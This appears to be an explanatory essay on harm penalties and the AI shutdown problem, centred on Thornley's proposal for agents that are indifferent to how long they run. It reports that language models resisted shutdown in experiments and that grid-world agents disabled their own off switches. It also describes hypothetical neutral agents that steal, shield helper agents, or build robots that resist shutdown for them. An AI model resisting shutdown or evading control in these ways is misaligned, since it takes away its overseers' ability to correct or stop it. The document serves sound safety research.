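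In 2022, Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a definition of harm that depends on whether the act caused the bad outcome. They used Halpern's account of causation, which lets us keep some of the actual facts fixed while we imagine that the act didn't happen. If a patient dies of an allergic reaction to a drug before her disease can kill her, we keep fixed the fact that the disease did not kill her and imagine that she never took the drug. She then survives, so the drug caused her death. In the case of the poisoners, the man survives only if we remove both doses, so on Halpern's account the two doses together are the cause of his death, and each is part of that cause.

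Their definition compares the outcome with a default level of utility as well as with what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a man buys a bottle of wine, thinks of giving it to his neighbour, and then drinks it himself. The neighbour would have been better off with the wine, but it would be strange to say that the man harmed her. Under this definition he did not harm her if the default is that people do not get free wine from their neighbours.

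The causal definition is better for deciding who is to blame for a death, but it could make a poor penalty for a machine that has to choose a treatment. For example, a patient may be certain to die without drug B and have an 80% chance of surviving with it. In the other 20% of cases, the drug would cause her death. If these deaths count as harm, giving her the drug scores 0.8 − 0.2λ, and doing nothing scores 0. A machine with λ above 4 would let her die to avoid the risk of killing her. The counterfactual measure avoids this mistake, but it also assigns no harm to the poisoners.

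### An agent that doesn't mind when it is shut down

The engineer might also want an agent not to care about something it can affect. The standard example is its own shutdown. An agent with almost any goal can usually achieve more while it is running, so it may have a reason to stop people from switching it off. Side-effect penalties don't always remove this reason. In another grid world, an agent under the inaction baseline disabled its own off switch when the penalty applied only to reducing what it could still bring about. Avoiding shutdown increases what it can bring about, so it incurred no penalty.

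Language models have shown some resistance to shutdown too. In an experiment reviewed in Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. When a user prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad considers these results weak evidence that models would resist in a catastrophe, because nothing in the task was harmful. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting once someone explained how to carry out the shutdown.

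Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes a way to prevent resistance even in an agent with bad goals. He calls a possible "life" of an agent a *trajectory*, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. The proposal is to train agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST:

- the agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length;
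- it has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and has no preference if it would choose between them at random. This is close to the definition behind the sceptic's argument against the comet agent, but it isn't a problem here, because Thornley doesn't claim that this is what people ordinarily mean by "preference". An engineer who wants to be able to switch a machine off only needs to know what it will do.

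Suppose an agent wants to make paperclips, and X is a short life with 5 paperclips, Y is a long life with 5, and Y+ is a long life with 6. A POST-agent always chooses Y+ over Y, but it chooses at random between X and Y and between X and Y+. No single utility scale can represent this, because X would need the same utility as both Y and Y+, which would then have the same utility as each other. Philosophers call such preferences *incomplete*. Thornley thinks they are common. Someone might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though she prefers mint with chips to mint without. Enough raisins in the mint would make Thornley choose the pistachio, but no number of paperclips would make a POST-agent prefer one length of life to another.

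The preferences have to be incomplete because any small improvement to one option breaks ordinary indifference. If an agent with complete preferences were indifferent between a short life and a long one, one extra paperclip in the long life would make it prefer that life and perhaps resist shutdown.

Incomplete preferences can expose an agent to a money pump. It might swap Y+ for X, having no preference between them, then swap X for Y and end up with one paperclip fewer. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers think it is irrational to let past choices affect present ones this way, but he points out that an engineer only needs it to be possible.

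### How neutrality follows

A POST-agent chooses at random between lives of different lengths, but real agents seldom choose between lives of known length. They choose between *lotteries*, which give each possible length some probability. Thornley uses the learning argument for regularity to argue that a competent agent will never give any possible length a probability of zero. If he is right, resisting and allowing shutdown lead to the same possible lengths with different probabilities, so the agent can prefer one to the other rather than choosing at random and resisting half the time.

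To work out which it will prefer, Thornley adds a condition called *neutrality*. Under this condition, an agent with no preference between several outcomes won't give anything up to shift probability from one to another. For example, if an ice cream shop gives away a flavour chosen by the spin of a wheel, and you have no preference between the flavours, you shouldn't pay the owner a dollar to make one of them more likely. A POST-agent has no preference between lives of different lengths, so it won't give anything up to make a long life more likely.

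His example is an agent that can spend one paperclip's worth of effort on resisting shutdown.

| | Probability of early shutdown | Paperclips if early | Paperclips if late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips will resist shutdown. A neutral agent will allow it, because it makes one more paperclip that way whether the shutdown comes early or late. Thornley thinks resistance will nearly always use up at least a little time or energy that the agent could have spent on its goals, so a neutral agent will nearly always allow shutdown. It might still build a paperclip factory on top of the off switch if that were the best site. But it would not go looking for the switch, so having several switches in different places should be enough protection.

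Neutrality alone doesn't tell the agent what to do when one option is better for a short life and another is better for a long one. With some further conditions, Thornley derives a stronger rule that does. An ordinary agent that maximizes expected utility chooses the option X with the highest value of

Σ P(l | X) × u(X, l),

where l runs over the possible lengths and u(X, l) is the expected utility of X given a life of length l. Thornley's agent chooses the option with the highest value of

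Σ u(X, l).

The agent adds up an option's value across the lengths of time it might run, without weighting each length by its probability. Suppose it can earn its user $1 now, or invest and earn $3 later if it is still running. Taking the dollar is worth 1 if the agent stops early and 1 if it keeps running, for a total of 2. Investing is worth 0 if it stops early and 3 if it keeps running, for a total of 3, so it invests. An engineer can scale the utilities so that the agent acts as if some lengths were more likely than others, but she can't make it act as if it could change those probabilities.

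The agent treats the time of its shutdown as an uncontrollable outcome, even if it knows it could control that time. Thornley compares it to a person who is certain that she can't affect her chance of dying at any moment. She would not pay for an operation to prolong her life, but she would still save for her old age, and she would take care crossing the road because she could be injured. In the same way, a neutral robot can try to avoid being hit by a car, because an accident is not a shutdown signal.

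### What neutrality costs

Someone who thought she couldn't affect her chance of dying might also be reckless, and Thornley accepts that neutral agents will be. In his example, an agent can earn its user $1 honestly or steal $2. If it steals, there is a 99% chance that people will shut it down at the next step, compared with 1% if it works honestly. If it is still running after that, it will earn another $100. On average, honest work earns

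0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 101 = $100,

and stealing earns

0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 102 = $3.

The neutral agent steals because stealing gets it a dollar more for each length of life. Thornley replies that the agent will then let its owners shut it down and retrain it to dislike stealing. This reply is reasonable if somebody notices the theft and the damage is small enough to repair.

Thorstad thinks the loss is more general. He compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that he will either go to jail for not paying his taxes or he won't, and that in both cases he will wish he had kept his money. This reasoning leaves out the fact that paying makes jail less likely, just as the comet agent's column-by-column comparison left out the effect of the research programme. Thorstad describes a grid world in which an agent can press a button to extend its life from two steps to five, which gives it time to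 collect more coins. An ordinary agent presses the button, but a neutral one trained by Thornley's method presses it only some of the time. The loss grows without limit as we put more coins within reach of the longer life.

Thornley had already answered a version of this comparison. The tax-dodger makes a mistake because he would rather pay and stay free than keep his money and go to jail. The neutral agent has no preference between a long life and a short one, so its reasoning isn't a mistake by its own standards. This defends the agent's rationality, but it doesn't help a user who wanted the coins, because she has a preference about how long the agent keeps working that the agent doesn't share.

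Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist when shutdown really matters. Thorstad suggests that an agent that cared about people's wishes would treat an urgent request to shut down as evidence that something terrible would happen if it kept running, and would want to stop. Thornley would be glad to have such an agent, but he offers POST as a third line of defence in case engineers fail to give agents the right goals and also fail to train them not to resist.

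### Training for neutrality

Thornley's training method gives an agent less reward each time it repeats a trajectory length. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between lengths. It does best by choosing lengths at random and then pursuing its goal as well as it can in whatever time it has. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley et al. trained simple agents this way in grid worlds, and the agents learned to do both.

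In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural-network agents and language models. In a post of the same name about the results, they report that the neural-network agents scored 11% or 18% higher for "usefulness" than agents with a more conventional reward, depending on the learning algorithm. This does not answer Thorstad's objection, because the measure compares the agent's score with the best possible score for a life of the same length. An agent that picks a short life and collects the only coin within reach therefore gets the highest possible score.

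The researchers also tested the language models in a setting unlike their training, where they could pay to influence when shutdown occurred.

| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where this was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

A fully neutral agent would never pay, so the models were some way from neutral. Paying was almost never their most likely choice, but a model that samples its answers according to their probabilities would still pay at least about a quarter of the time.

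### The agents it creates

An agent that accepts its own shutdown might still build other agents that don't. Thornley replies that the easiest way for an agent to get help is to copy itself, and its copies would be neutral too. To make a capable agent that wasn't neutral, it would probably have to train one, and it would then have to find a way to make the new agent do what it wanted. He also thinks people could watch for the creation of such agents more easily than for every possible form of resistance.

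The reply is less convincing if other capable systems are already available, because the agent could then recruit one without training it. POST also leaves a gap here, because it concerns only the length of the agent's own life. Suppose the agent will run for ten steps in any case, and its helper may run for five or ten. These trajectories have the same length, so the agent is free to prefer the one in which its helper lasts longer, and to sacrifice other things for it. It could protect its helper from shutdown for the same reason that a neutral robot avoids cars.

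A neutral agent could even have a reason to build a machine that protects it from shutdown. Thornley adapts an example from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues. An agent will earn $2 and then see the result of a coin toss. If the result is bad, it will run for one more step and earn nothing more. If the result is good, people will probably shut it down at once, but if they don't, it will earn another $3. Before the toss, it can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the result is good. The robot raises the chance of a good result followed by a long life from 0.1 to 0.4.

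| | Average earnings, short life | Average earnings, long life | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | 2 | 2.50 | 4.50 |
| Free robot | 2 | 3.33 | 5.33 |
| Robot costing $1 | 1 | 2.33 | 3.33 |

The agent doesn't care whether its life is long, but it does care how much it earns if it is. Most long lives follow a bad result when there is no robot, but nearly half follow a good one when there is, so the robot raises average earnings in a long life. The agent will build the robot if it costs less than about 42 cents.

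After the toss, the agent would no longer have a reason to spend resources on resistance, so the problem arises only if it can commit itself in advance. Thornley suggests making such commitments require a lot of resources. He also expects a neutral agent to build the robot in whatever way uses the fewest resources, even if that makes an immediate shutdown almost certain. Since hiding the work would usually take extra resources, people would have a good chance of noticing the robot and switching the agent off before the robot was finished.
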